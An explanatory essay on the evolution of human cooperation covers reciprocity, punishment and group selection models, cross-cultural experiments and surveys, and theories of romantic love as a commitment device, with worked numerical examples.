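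This sum assumes that everyone understands why a helper refused, but a crude scoring system would penalise someone even for refusing to help a known cheat. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found in *Stern-Judging* that selection in their model led to a norm that avoids this. Under this norm, people earn a good reputation by helping those with good reputations or refusing those with bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing the reverse. A person who helps a cheat out of pity therefore loses their good standing. The model also included selection between groups, so the result does not come from reputation alone.

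Other norms besides stern judging also sustain cooperation. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* describes a well-known set of norms, the "leading eight". Once a whole population has adopted any one of them, nearly everyone helps. All such norms require information about how people have behaved, and humans get much of it through gossip.

A disappointed partner can also leave. It often loses less by leaving than by retaliating, but leaving can help cheats as well as hurt them. Suppose that a refuser finds a new, trusting partner every round. It earns 3 each time, while each member of a faithful pair earns 2. If finding each new partner takes an extra round, the refuser's average drops to 1.5, less than the faithful partners earn. The success of cheating therefore depends on how easily cheats can find new partners, and Leimar and McNamara discuss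 models in which either the losses from switching partners or better detection of cheats keeps cooperation going.

Another model is the "biological market", in which one kind of organism makes offers and another chooses between them. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish but prefer to eat the mucus that protects the skin. When a cleaner does this, the larger fish leaves or chases it. In many such markets, the return benefit is a by-product of something the partner would do anyway. Ants that feed on a plant's nectar, for example, protect the plant from its enemies while foraging, so the plant does not need to track whether they return the benefit.

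### Punishment

Refusing to help a cheat is a mild form of punishment. In *Reciprocity*, Guala distinguishes theories of "weak" reciprocity, in which people deter free-riders at little loss to themselves and gain from long-term cooperation, from theories of "strong" reciprocity, in which people punish at a loss to themselves even when they will not meet the offender again. In models, this second kind of punishment has much stronger effects, which are not always good.

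Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study the evolution of culture, argued in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, including cooperation. Consider a group of ten people with a rule that costs each of them 1 to follow. If anyone breaks it, each of the other nine spends 0.2 to fine the offender 0.5. The offender saves 1 but loses 4.5, so everyone does better to obey. This is true whether the rule requires hunters to share meat or forbids everyone to eat a perfectly nourishing food.

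Punishment has its own free-rider problem. Someone who obeys the rule but leaves the fining to others saves 0.2 per offence. Once nearly everyone obeys, offences are rare and this saving is tiny, so a small penalty for failing to punish may be enough to deter free-riding. It is harder to explain how punishment could start. A single punisher among nine offenders spends 1.8 to fine them all, but they keep offending because the fine of 0.5 is less than the 1 each saves by disobeying. Models of punishment are therefore better at explaining why norms last than why a group has one norm and not another. Competition between groups might explain the latter.

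### Selection between groups

In the 1960s many biologists still explained behaviour by its benefit to the species. Konrad Lorenz, for instance, thought that animals held back in fights with their own kind so as not to endanger the species' survival. One problem with such explanations was that selfish mutants could take over from within. The explanations also came to look unnecessary. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price argued that restraint could benefit the individual animal, because an opponent might retaliate.

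Later models revived the idea of group selection by separating selection within groups from selection between them. Suppose one group of 100 animals has 90 helpers and another has 10. Without any help, each animal would have 5 offspring. Each helper has 1 fewer, but its help adds 3 to its group's total, shared equally among all members. In the first group, helpers average 6.7 offspring and the others 7.7. In the second, helpers average 4.3 and the others 5.3. The proportion of helpers falls in both groups, from 90% to 89% and from 10% to 8%. But the first group has so many more offspring that the proportion across both groups rises from 50% to 54%.

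If the groups had started with 55 and 45 helpers, the overall proportion would have fallen to 46%. In this model, helping spreads only if differences between groups make up more than *c*/*b* of all the variation, which here is a third. This is Hamilton's rule again, with the groups' share of the variation in place of relatedness. This condition also explains why many biologists remained sceptical, because animals that move between groups carry their genes with them, and a little movement is enough to make groups alike.

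Nowak describes a model in which groups split when they reach a maximum size *n*, and each split eliminates another group, so there are always *m* groups. Offspring stay in the group they were born in. The payoffs for this model in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* imply that a population of cooperators can resist defectors if *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*. If *b*/*c* is 3, ten groups of up to ten animals would meet this condition, but ten groups of up to 50 would not. The result assumes that selection is weak and that groups rarely split.

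Cultural group selection acts on customs that people learn from each other. It may start more easily than genetic group selection, for two reasons. First, migrants can adopt local customs, even though they can't change their genes, and they are especially likely to do so if locals punish those who don't. Groups can therefore stay different despite a lot of migration. Second, a custom can spread without anyone dying, because a losing group may join the winners or a struggling group may copy its neighbours. This process favours norms that make groups successful, which would include some generous norms but could also include raiding the neighbours.

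### Why repetition and group competition may need each other

In *Super-additive cooperation* (2024), Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues argue that neither repeated interactions nor competition between groups reliably produces cooperation on its own. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, players in their game can choose how much to help. One player starts with an endowment of 1 and gives any part of it to the other, who receives twice that amount. The second player then does the same in return. A strategy consists of an opening gift and a rule for how much to give in response to the partner's last gift. Efferson and colleagues simulated populations of 40 groups of 24 members under 936 combinations of assumptions, running each combination 50 times.

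When pairs within a group played 100 rounds and groups did not compete, selfish populations often became cooperative at first. The strategies that spread were "escalating" ones, in which players opened with a large gift and responded to small gifts with larger ones until both partners were giving everything. But this cooperation lasted only when the simulation restricted players to a very simple set of response rules.

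An invented example shows why. Suppose that everyone opens by giving 1, and that there are two kinds of escalating player. Lenient players give 0.8 to someone who gave them nothing, and strict players give 0.2. Both give 1 in return for 1, and their gifts rise linearly in between. As long as everyone gives 1, the two kinds behave identically, so selection cannot favour the strict ones and their numbers drift at random. Now suppose a mutant always gives 0.9. A lenient partner responds with 0.98, so the mutant saves 0.1 and loses only 0.04 (0.02 doubled), and does better than everyone else. A strict partner responds with 0.92, so the mutant loses 0.16 and does worse. Cooperation is therefore safe only while enough players are strict, and drift can make them rare.

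Efferson and colleagues call strategies like the mutant's "ambiguous", because they answer low gifts with higher ones and high gifts with lower ones. In their simulations, ambiguous players did not last either, because "de-escalating" players, who always give back less than they receive, displaced them. Cooperation then collapsed. If two partners each return 90% of what they just got, their gifts shrink to about a third of the original size after ten moves. Playing 1,000 rounds instead of 100 made almost no difference, and neither did quadrupling gifts instead of doubling them. Allowing mistakes did not restore cooperation. Ernst Fehr, one of the researchers, said in the University of Zurich's *Combination of Group Competition and Repeated Interactions Promotes Cooperation* (2024) that the result "completely contradicts the mainstream".

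Group competition alone did little better. In these simulations each person played once with a member of their own group and once with a member of a neighbouring group, and then the two groups sometimes fought, with the richer more likely to win. Cooperation within groups evolved only when three conditions held together:

- Few people moved between groups. (A third of each group still moved every generation, against two-thirds in the other simulations.)
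- The richer group was very likely to win.
- People moved before playing rather than after. Otherwise, they took the gains from cooperation with them, and a cooperative group was no richer than its rivals when the fighting started.

Winning could also work against a cooperative group, because the winners replaced the losing group with an offshoot of their own. If groups stayed where they were, the two cooperative groups then had to compete with each other.

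With both mechanisms together, cooperation within groups evolved under a much wider range of conditions, even in populations that started entirely selfish. Repeated dealings made cooperation profitable but fragile, so group competition only had to favour groups where it survived over groups where it had begun to decay. Differences between groups made up only about 4–7% of the variation in strategies, which would be far too little in the two-group example above. Players evolved to open generously and escalate cooperation with their own group, but to open with little and de-escalate with outsiders.

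Defenders of reciprocity do not seem to have published a direct reply, but other research offers some answers. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* studies players who either help or refuse, and who remember several rounds. When helpers give up little enough relative to the benefit they provide, more strategies sustain cooperation than sustain mutual refusal, and longer memories widen the gap. Nearly all of these cooperative strategies remain close to stable if errors are very rare. Their greater number makes a random mutant more likely to be near one, but it does not show that cooperation will last, and Efferson and colleagues cite other models in which longer memory undermines cooperation. Rossetti and Hilbe (2024) compared models of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with experiments on people. The models were good at predicting when people cooperate, but less good at predicting which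 strategies they use when a game has no fixed end.

A better defence, I suspect most biologists would say, is that real partners can leave.

These simulations assigned partners at random, and a player who received slightly less than it gave could respond only by changing its next gift. If players could have looked for better partners, the mutant that gave 0.9 might have lost its partner. Repeated interaction may therefore need another mechanism to sustain cooperation, but group competition is not the only possible one.

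### Insiders and outsiders in Papua New Guinea

Efferson and colleagues also had people play the game in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, where the state has relatively little influence on daily life. The players came from two groups of farmers, the Ngenika and the Perepka, who lived about 30 km apart and had no memory of hostilities between them. Each player received five kina, about half of what a labourer could earn on a good day. The first player in each pair could send any whole number of kina to the second, and the researchers doubled it. Before learning how much the first player had sent, the second player decided how much to return for each possible gift, and the researchers doubled that too. Each pair played only once, and players learned their partner's group but not who the partner was.

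The 36 first players paired with someone from their own group sent much more than the 37 paired with an outsider. Second players tended to return more when they received more, whoever their partner was, but they typically returned more than they had received from insiders and less than they had received from outsiders. The same combination of escalating and de-escalating responses evolved in the simulations with both mechanisms, and neither mechanism alone reliably produced it.

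This striking match is weaker evidence about the distant past than it looks, because both groups could have learned this behaviour from their parents and neighbours, whatever their genes. First players may also have sent more to insiders simply because they expected more back, although that cannot explain the generosity of second players, who got nothing back for what they gave. Part of the prediction about outsiders also comes from chance. Dealings with outsiders had little effect on fitness in the simulations, so selection on responses to an outsider's large gift was weak, and those responses drifted to middling values.

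### Kindness with conditions

If these models are roughly right, selection among non-relatives mostly favoured conditional kindness. With *w* at 0.9, a player who helps unconditionally loses 10 on average against one who always refuses, while a tit-for-tat player loses 1. Under stern judging, helping someone with a bad reputation damages the helper's own. Partner choice rewards kindness to those who have something to offer and could go elsewhere, so it does little for people too ill or too poor to be useful partners. Competition between groups favours kindness to members of one's own group.

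The conditions apply to people's behaviour, but not necessarily to their feelings. Someone who loves a friend for the friend's own sake, but stops after a serious betrayal, may behave much like a forgiving tit-for-tat player without keeping track of favours.

Many people nevertheless think they should care about strangers who can never repay them, a value that none of these models directly predicts. It might come from motives that evolved for dealing with friends and neighbours and now extend to strangers, from norms that groups enforce, or from reasoning. The models also don't specify who counts as an insider. Efferson and colleagues assigned their simulated players to groups of 24, whereas people can come to see a nation or a religion of millions as their own group. Even when paired with outsiders, most of the second players in Papua New Guinea returned part of what they received, although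 they could have kept everything.

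## Experiments and surveys on human cooperation

About two-thirds of people will give up some money for a shared cause in the hope that a stranger does the same. That is the main result of the largest experiment on cooperation so far, which had 101,123 participants in 125 countries. The economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk report it in *Homo cooperans* (2026).

Interviewers for the Gallup World Poll, an international survey, offered each participant a choice between two sums of money, $100 or $70 in the American version. If a participant and an anonymous partner from the same country both took $70, a climate charity would receive $400. Someone who cares only about their own money should take the $100, whatever the partner does.

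This is a gentler game than the prisoner's dilemma, because a refuser gains nothing from a partner's cooperation and so nobody can exploit anybody. The risk for a cooperator is that the partner refuses and the $30 achieves nothing. Suppose a player values each dollar given to the charity at *v* dollars, and thinks the partner will cooperate with probability *q*. Cooperating makes sense if 400*vq* > 30, or

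*v* > 0.075/*q*

After the choice, interviewers asked participants how many out of 100 people in their country would take the $70. The average guess was 47 and the true figure was 69, according to *Homo cooperans* (2026), a summary by Chopra's university, Frankfurt School. In the formula, someone who expects 47% to cooperate has to value a donated dollar at 16 cents or more, while someone who expects 69% only has to value it at 11 cents.

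People who expected more cooperation cooperated more. That alone doesn't show that beliefs affect cooperation, since people who had just taken the $100 may have liked to think that everyone else would too. But the economists gave half of the participants some information about other people before they chose. This made their beliefs more accurate and increased cooperation, so beliefs do affect whether people cooperate.

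Norms and preferences also predicted cooperation, but these results are harder to interpret. According to the study's replication instructions (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2026), the question about norms asks whether people in the participant's country should try to fight global warming, and the one about preferences for the common good asks whether the participant would give 1% of household income to fight it. Someone worried about the climate has a reason to say yes to both and to take the $70, so the answers may reflect attitudes to the climate more than cooperation in general. A question about giving part of an unexpected $1,600 to "a good cause" avoids this problem, and Frankfurt School reports that helpful people were also more likely to cooperate.

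The stakes were small. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on half of the sample, explains that the choice was hypothetical in 11 countries. In the other 114, the researchers would pick one country at random and pay one in ten participants there, so each choice had about a 1 in 1,140 chance of counting for real money, and the expected cost of cooperating was less than three cents. Many participants probably answered as if $30 were at stake, but some may not have.

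People seem more willing to cooperate when they give up little by doing so. Van Lange and Bergmann, in *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups*, describe experiments in which people choose one item from a set, such as two green apples and one red one. If someone else will choose after them, around 70% or more take a green apple, which leaves the other person a choice. Cooperation is less common in a prisoner's dilemma. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* reports such a game with 18,411 people, in which the cooperation rate was 36% in China, 42% in Australia and 49% in Bolivia. Because the rate depends on the game, no single figure should be treated as the share of humans who are cooperative.

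### Why some countries cooperate more than others

In the 125-country experiment, cooperation ranged from 28% in Egypt to about 92% in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan, and was above half in 121 countries. The charity gets its money only if both partners cooperate, so these differences lead to even larger differences in how often it gets paid. Two random Egyptians would both cooperate about 8% of the time, and two random Swedes about 84%.

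Andre and colleagues found that the more two countries' answers differed on the World Values Survey, a questionnaire about beliefs and customs, the more their rates of cooperation differed. Richer countries also cooperated more, with a correlation of 0.62 between cooperation and the logarithm of income per person. The payments may partly explain this. The researchers adjusted them for local prices, so that $30 would buy about the same everywhere, but $30 is a much larger share of a poor person's income. This could help explain why 56% cooperated in sub-Saharan Africa and 83% in western Europe. It can hardly explain Egypt's result, because Egypt is far from the poorest country in the sample.

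Populations that separated longer ago, judging by their genes and languages, also differ more in cooperation. The same is true of migrants from different places who now live in the same country. These data can't show whether the differences are genetic or cultural, because migrants pass on customs as well as genes to their children, and customs drift apart over the centuries much as languages do.

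### Paying to punish

Older experiments mostly used the public goods game. In the classic experiment on costly punishment, economists in Zurich put students in groups of four and gave each student 20 units of money. Every unit a student put into a common pot paid 0.4 units to each of the four, so the student lost 0.6 and the group gained 0.6. Over six rounds, contributions fell. In six other rounds, students could see what the others had contributed and pay 1 unit to make any of them lose 3. Contributions rose, and students put most of their money into the pot.

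The experimenters reshuffled the groups so that no two students met twice. A student who punished a free-rider therefore could not benefit if the free-rider reformed. Students reported being angry at free-riders, and this anger may be the proximate reason they paid to punish them.

Punishment is a wasteful way to raise contributions, though. Each unit spent on it destroys 4 units in total, and each extra unit in the pot creates only 0.6, so each unit spent on punishment has to raise contributions by almost seven units before the students as a whole gain.

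In later experiments, some people also punished players who had contributed a lot. Andre and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Herrmann and others, in which students in 15 countries played public goods games. This kind of punishment was more common in countries with weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. The finding is hard to reconcile with the view that humans have a general taste for punishing free-riders. It fits better with Boyd and Richerson's argument that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour.

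Students are also unrepresentative of people in general. In 2001, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues reported results from public goods games in seven small-scale societies. Cooperation varied widely, and people cooperated more in societies that traded more in markets and where cooperation mattered more to local life. The project also included the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum in one society to more than half in another. With so few societies, it is hard to know which of their many differences caused the variation.

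Countries may not differ consistently in how much they cooperate. Spadaro and colleagues combined more than 1,500 cooperation studies going back to 1958 and found no significant differences between societies. Andre and colleagues reply that those studies used many different games, mostly with students, and that statistical corrections for this may have hidden real differences. That is plausible, since their own measure, a climate game, agrees with the two largest studies that used the same game in every country. But the climate game accounts for only about 9% of the variation between countries in the 42-nation prisoner's dilemma, so a country's rank depends heavily on which game its people play.

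### Why be generous to a stranger?

*Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of a traveller who tips a waiter in a country they will never visit again. The waiter is not a relative and cannot return the favour, and nobody who knows the traveller is watching. People are often just as generous in experiments where one player simply divides money with an anonymous stranger.

One explanation is that the generosity comes from an old psychology that now misfires. Efferson and colleagues describe this view but reject it. It holds that ancestral groups were small, so people who met once would probably meet again. They could not be sure of this, but helping someone they never saw again wasted only a little effort, whereas cheating a future neighbour could ruin a valuable relationship. Selection therefore favoured people who treated every stranger as a possible long-term partner,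 and their descendants still do so, even in restaurants abroad.

The prisoner's dilemma from the previous section shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that the stranger plays tit-for-tat, and that there is a probability *p* that this is the start of a long relationship, with a 0.9 chance of another round each time. As before, helping earns 20 in a long relationship and always refusing earns 3, against 2 and 3 in a single meeting. Helping is better on average if

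20*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 3

which is true whenever *p* is more than 1/18. Someone who is 94% sure of never seeing the stranger again should still help.

Even a chance meeting makes another one more likely. In the simulations in *Meeting now suggests we will meet again* (2013), this happens simply because individuals tend to stay near where they have been. Ancestral strangers who met at a waterhole were likely to be there again.

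The weak point is the assumption that an initial refusal to help prevents any later cooperation. According to *Why humans might help strangers*, a well-known model of this idea relies on an unforgiving version of tit-for-tat. Suppose instead that a person who refuses at first can make amends by helping in the second round, while the partner retaliates, and that both help from then on. The person who refused then gets 18.3 from a long relationship, only 1.7 less than if they had helped from the start. Helping a stranger is now better only if *p* is above about 37%, so the misfiring explanation is much stronger if our ancestors did not forgive an initial refusal.

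The rival explanation is that generosity to strangers is an adaptation shaped by competition between groups, which favoured norms that people help group members they didn't know. On this view, a traveller who tips is following their group's norms.

The misfiring explanation predicts that signs of a future meeting, such as living nearby, will make people more generous even when they know the meeting won't happen. It also predicts that people will stay generous in carefully anonymous experiments, because their psychology doesn't fully respond to what the experimenter tells them. The group-competition explanation predicts that generosity will follow local norms and drop sharply toward people outside the group that shares them. These predictions overlap. People usually expect to meet members of their own group more often than outsiders, so both explanations can account for why the villagers in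 Papua New Guinea gave more to insiders.

### A test among Kenyan herders

Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, tried to separate the two explanations in northern Kenya. The Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana peoples there herd livestock, compete for pasture and water, and often raid each other's cattle. Handley and Mathew asked 759 people from these groups whether they agreed with 49 norms about family life, theft, raiding and other matters.

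From the answers they calculated cultural *F*ST, the proportion of the variation in a norm that lies between two groups. For two groups of equal size in which proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂ agree with the norm, and *p̄* is the average of the two,

*F*ST = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² / 4*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)

If 80% of one group and 40% of the other agree, *F*ST is about 0.17, and if 62% and 58% agree, it is less than 0.002. Averaged over the 49 norms, *F*ST ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between the four peoples, and never exceeded 0.058 between clans of the same people. Genetic differences between neighbouring peoples are usually far smaller. Among 27 ethnic groups in one province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the largest genetic *F*ST was 0.002. Competition between groups can therefore act on much more cultural variation than genetic variation.

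Nearly all the participants then heard 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock. The stranger was from the same clan, another clan or another people, depending on the participant. Participants said whether the main character had acted rightly. According to the website ProSocial World (2020), approval of cooperation was well above 80% when the stranger belonged to the same people, and 40–60% otherwise. In Handley and Mathew's statistical model, raising cultural *F*ST from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the chance that a participant would approve. Geographic distance had no significant effect. Handley and Mathew take this as evidence against the misfiring explanation, because people who live close together are most likely to know each other.

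I would not put much weight on that last argument.

Cultural and geographic distance had a correlation of 0.93 in this sample, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. The analysis also gave nearly everyone who was asked about another people the same cultural distance, an average over all six pairs. It therefore shows mainly that the herders favour their own people, which both sides expected. Handley and Mathew reply that differences in raiding norms predicted approval best and correlated less with geography (0.63). This helps their case, but the averaging affects those figures too. The participants judged a character in a story, so the study did not measure whether they would share their own wells.

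The Rendille are an exception. They approved of helping the Samburu more often than helping another Rendille clan, although the other clan was culturally much closer to them. Handley and Mathew suggest that the Rendille, who are few and militarily weak, need the Samburu as friends, and that their elders may have agreed on this policy through discussion. If so, groups can deliberately extend their norms to outsiders, without waiting for less friendly groups to die out.

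Raiding is better evidence for group competition. In one Turkana area it causes half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know this, and elders sometimes try to negotiate peace. Yet Turkana norms encourage raids on other peoples while forbidding raids on fellow Turkana, who number nearly a million and are mostly strangers to one another. Handley and Mathew argue that if people simply adopted whatever norms benefited them, they would have extended the ban to neighbouring peoples. They may be right, but young men who come home with cattle may benefit from raiding even if the community as a whole does not.

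Participants were especially likely to approve of sharing relief food with a hungry woman and helping an injured man get to hospital, and the stranger's ethnic group made the least difference in these two stories. Empathy might explain this. The Kenyan state, which provides hospitals for everyone, may also have spread norms of helping people from any ethnic group. Participants were least likely to approve of trusting a stranger to sell a cow and bring back the money.

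### Seven kinds of cooperation in 256 societies

Norms about whom to help differ, but people might still agree about which kinds of behaviour are good. According to the theory of "morality as cooperation", moral rules solve problems of cooperation that recur in all human societies. It predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Problem it helps to solve |
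|---|---|
| Helping family | Directing help to relatives |
| Loyalty to one's group | Acting together for a shared benefit |
| Returning favours | Sustaining exchange when cheating is tempting |
| Bravery | Settling contests by showing strength |
| Deference to superiors | Settling contests by giving way |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | Bargaining without a fight |
| Respecting prior possession | Avoiding fights over who owns what |

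Researchers tested this with the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. They read accounts of 60 societies, looked for passages about each of the seven behaviours, and recorded whether people in that society considered it good or bad. They found most of the seven in most societies, about equally often in every region, and in 961 of 962 cases people approved. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia. People there admired a man who stole openly from others because it showed that he was not afraid of them, and in this case they valued bravery above respect for property.

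A later study used a computer program to analyse the archive's other 196 societies. The researchers compiled a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven behaviours, and the program counted these words in passages about morality. Again, most of the seven appeared in most societies, with minor differences between regions and between ways of getting food. The results agreed reasonably well with the earlier hand-coding. Where a behaviour was missing, the society may not have valued it, or the ethnographer may not have written about it.

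This is good evidence that approval of cooperation is very widespread. It is weaker evidence that morality is mostly about cooperation, because the researchers searched only for these seven behaviours and did not count rules that might not fit, such as those about food or sex. The categories are also broad enough to hide serious disagreements. A Turkana cattle raid displays bravery and loyalty to the group, but the Samburu who lose their cattle would presumably condemn it as a failure to respect prior possession.

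Values can be widely approved without being innate. Every lasting society has had to raise children, share food and settle disputes. Societies that despised people for returning favours would probably have collapsed or copied their neighbours, so cultural evolution could have produced this wide approval. People may also have worked out some of these values for themselves, just as boats almost everywhere are narrow at the front even though the design isn't innate.

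Studies of children can help show how much of human cooperation is learned. Amir, Ahl and colleagues (2026) found in *The emergence of cooperative behaviors, norms, and strategies across five diverse societies* that some children chose whatever brought them the largest reward, some generally cooperated, and some adjusted to what their partner did. The mix changed with age and differed between societies. The differences between societies suggest that children learn much of this behavior from the people around them, although the changes with age could also come from maturation.

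## Theories of romantic love and the comparative evidence

Couples who raise children together risk much more on each other than anyone in those experiments risked on a stranger, and they are usually no more closely related than strangers are. Many would say they take that risk because they fell in love.

In evolutionary research, "romantic love" usually means being in love, an intense state, mostly early in a relationship, in which someone thinks obsessively about one person, idealises them and wants to be near them. Felesina and Bode (2026), in *Romantic love as regulatory co-option of maternal-bonding circuitry*, say it typically lasts one to two years. Psychologists call the calmer affection of established couples companionate love, though some people seem never to stop being in love. Fletcher, Simpson and colleagues (2015), in *Pair-Bonding, Romantic Love, and Evolution*, cite an American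 survey in which 40% of women and 35% of men married for over 30 years said they were "very intensely in love".

Love differs from sexual desire too. According to *Defining the Brain Systems of Lust, Romantic Attraction, and Attachment* (Fisher, Aron and colleagues, 2002), middle-aged people who took testosterone to increase their desire thought about sex more and had more of it, but did not report more romantic passion or attachment. Love is also distinct from a pair bond, the lasting attachment between two mates. Unrequited love produces no bond, and couples in arranged marriages can form one without having been in love.

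### Staying when a better offer comes along

In the models of cooperation between non-relatives, the freedom to leave a bad partner helped to limit cheating. For couples, the same freedom creates a problem, which the economist Robert Frank described in 1988. Gelbart, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *The function of love*, retell his comparison with renting a flat. A landlord would gain by evicting a tenant whenever someone offered more rent, and a tenant would gain by moving whenever a cheaper flat came up. If both did this, neither could count on the arrangement lasting long enough to be worthwhile. A lease solves the problem by making it expensive to leave.

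People looking for a mate can't meet everyone first, so someone better may always turn up later. Suppose that having a child with a certain man is worth 10 to a woman if he stays and −5 if he leaves, while turning him down is worth 0. If he stays with probability *s*, she should accept him when

10*s* − 5(1 − *s*) > 0

which means that *s* has to be more than 1/3. Suppose there is an 80% chance that he will get a better offer. If he would certainly take it, *s* is only 0.2 and she should turn him down. If he loves her so much that he would take it only a quarter of the time, *s* is 0.8 and she can expect to gain 7. He loses some chances to trade up, but he gets a partner who would otherwise have refused him. The argument works equally well the other way round, if she is the one who might leave.

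Frank thought that love could make commitment believable precisely because people don't choose it by weighing up the alternatives. If a man chooses a woman because she is clever and rich, he has the same reason to leave her for someone cleverer and richer. But if he simply loves her, meeting such a person doesn't give him a reason to go. A promise to stay wouldn't be enough to convince her, because a man who planned to leave would promise too. Love also has to be visible and hard to fake, or else men could win women's trust without giving anything up.

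Fletcher and colleagues connect this theory to the slow growth of human children. In many hunter-gatherer societies, men don't produce more calories than they consume until they are about 18. Women in nomadic groups nevertheless give birth every three or four years, compared with every six to eight years among great apes, so a mother often has several dependent children at once. If a father's food and protection kept more of those children alive, selection would have favoured feelings that made him stay.

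Romantic love that lasts one or two years barely covers pregnancy and the baby's first year. It could start a bond that lasts long enough to raise a child, but companionate love or something else would have to maintain that bond.

### What people in 90 countries said

*Love as a Commitment Device* (Kowal, Bode and colleagues, 2024) tested the theory with answers from 86,310 people in 90 countries. Participants imagined meeting someone who had every quality they wanted but with whom they were not in love, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to marry this person. The researchers took reluctance to marry as a measure of how important love was to the participant.

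Researchers reasoned that if love holds couples together, it should matter most to people with the most to lose from a break-up. They therefore predicted that women, poorer people and people with more children would be the most reluctant to marry without love. The results supported all three predictions. Women scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than men on this reluctance, but the standardised coefficients for financial prospects and number of children were only −0.043 and 0.027, which would be hard to detect in a sample of ordinary size.

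Even the difference between the sexes may not be stable. Of eight earlier studies that used the same question, four found that love mattered more to men, three that it mattered more to women, and one found no difference. In the original study, love mattered much more to men. This variation is hard to explain by pregnancy and breastfeeding, which have always fallen to women. It would make more sense if women who can support themselves are freer to turn down a loveless marriage.

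A more basic problem is that the survey asked about the wrong person's love. According to Frank's theory, a husband's love protects a mother of three because it stops him from leaving her. The survey asked whether she would marry a man *she* did not love. A woman who feared abandonment might sensibly marry a devoted man she did not love. The prediction follows only if people assume that love will be mutual.

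Love was also more important to people in countries with a higher Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. The coefficient was 0.128, three times the size of the one for personal finances and opposite in sign. People in poor countries tend to have more children and less of a safety net, so the reasoning behind the other predictions suggests they should value love more.

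Kowal and colleagues suggest that films and popular culture in richer countries promote love as a goal in life. A supporter of Frank's theory could add that love is only one way to hold a couple together. Couples may stay together without it where families choose spouses and divorce is a disgrace. The low ratings in Ghana, Morocco and Iran might fit this explanation, but Indian participants did not give the lowest ratings, even though arranged marriage is very common in India. A better test would be whether love matters more where divorce is easy, after accounting for income.

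The survey is weak evidence for the commitment theory. It shows that most people would not want to marry someone they didn't love, but they could feel that way whatever love evolved for, or even if it has no evolved function.

### Does love ignore the alternatives?

Gelbart and colleagues tested Frank's theory more directly. They argue that if love evolved to help people resist better alternatives to their partner, it should not weaken as those alternatives improve, because that is when it is most needed.

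In one study, 191 American couples rated their ideal partner, themselves and each other on 20 traits. For each person, the researchers then calculated the proportion of other opposite-sex participants who would have suited that person less well than their partner did. People for whom this proportion was higher tended to be more in love (standardised coefficient 0.27). The same was true of 522 other couples (0.16) and of 8,805 people in 44 countries (0.21). When the researchers followed 166 couples for a year, people's love tended to fall if their partner had come to compare less well with the alternatives.

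In the studies of couples, the result held up when the researchers used only the partners' descriptions of themselves, which suggests that it isn't just due to people in love exaggerating their partner's good qualities.

Gelbart and colleagues conclude that love may instead lead people to limit their alternatives. Someone who proposes in front of a crowd makes it harder to find another partner later, even if they become interested in other people. The researchers give the example of the badminton player Liu Yuchen, who proposed publicly at the 2024 Olympics with a ring from a company that lets each customer buy only one in a lifetime. Each time one partner discourages other suitors, they become a safer choice for the other, who then has more reason to do the same. The couple can therefore become committed without either of them being irrational.

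To test this idea, they showed 253 single people a list of 23 loving acts, such as writing a song for someone. Some participants rated how strongly each act suggested that a person called Alex was in love with Taylor. Others rated how much less they would want to pursue someone who did these things for Taylor. The more an act suggested love, the more it put people off, with a correlation of −0.91 between the average ratings.

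Hearing about the song was unlikely to make people keener on Alex. The result shows that signs of love discourage rivals, but not that love evolved to do this. A trait can have effects it did not evolve to produce, as when a fox's paws flatten snow. Other signs of commitment, such as a joint mortgage, would probably discourage rivals too.

The evidence against Frank's theory is also less damaging than it looks. A coefficient of 0.21 means a partner's standing relative to the alternatives accounts for only about 4% of the variation in love. Some of the rest is measurement error, but even if love weakens a little when better partners are available, it could still make people much less likely to leave for them. In an earlier experiment, people prompted to feel love for their partner were better at suppressing thoughts of an attractive stranger, as Frank would expect.

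The biggest gap is that the American couples had typically been together for 13, 27 or 40 years, depending on the study, so love in the narrow sense had presumably faded for most of them. A better test would introduce people who have just fallen in love to someone who seems a better match than their partner. If they are as interested as single people are, Frank is wrong about early love. If they are less interested, the newer theory is at best incomplete.

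### What selection built love from

Theories that agree on the function of romantic love can still disagree about its origin. *Lust, Attraction, and Attachment in Mammalian Reproduction* (Fisher, 1998) proposes that mammals have three systems for mating, each with its own brain chemistry. Lust makes an animal want sex, attraction makes it focus on a preferred mate, and attachment keeps a couple together while they do the parenting their species requires. Fisher identifies human romantic love with the attraction system.

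The main evidence for separate systems is that they can operate independently. The testosterone result is one example. Another is that in about 90% of some 180 species of pair-living songbirds, birds also mate outside the pair. People, too, can be attached to a spouse, infatuated with a colleague and aroused by a stranger during the same period.

Bode (2023), in *Romantic love evolved by co-opting mother-infant bonding*, accepts that there are several systems but thinks Fisher misidentified them. He argues that selection reused the mechanisms that bond a mother to her baby, a process biologists call co-option. He compares this to punching holes in a bucket to make a watering can. In his account, a mother's attraction to her baby, attachment to it and obsessive thinking about it became parts of romantic love and combined with sexual desire and an older system for choosing mates.

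The timing fits the idea that romantic love evolved from parental love. Mammals have cared for their young for about 200 million years, far longer than human ancestors can have formed pair bonds. New parents and new lovers also behave alike. Both think of little but the other person, find them uniquely wonderful, hate to be apart from them, and use baby talk. Fisher's theory does less to explain why romantic love resembles parental love so closely.

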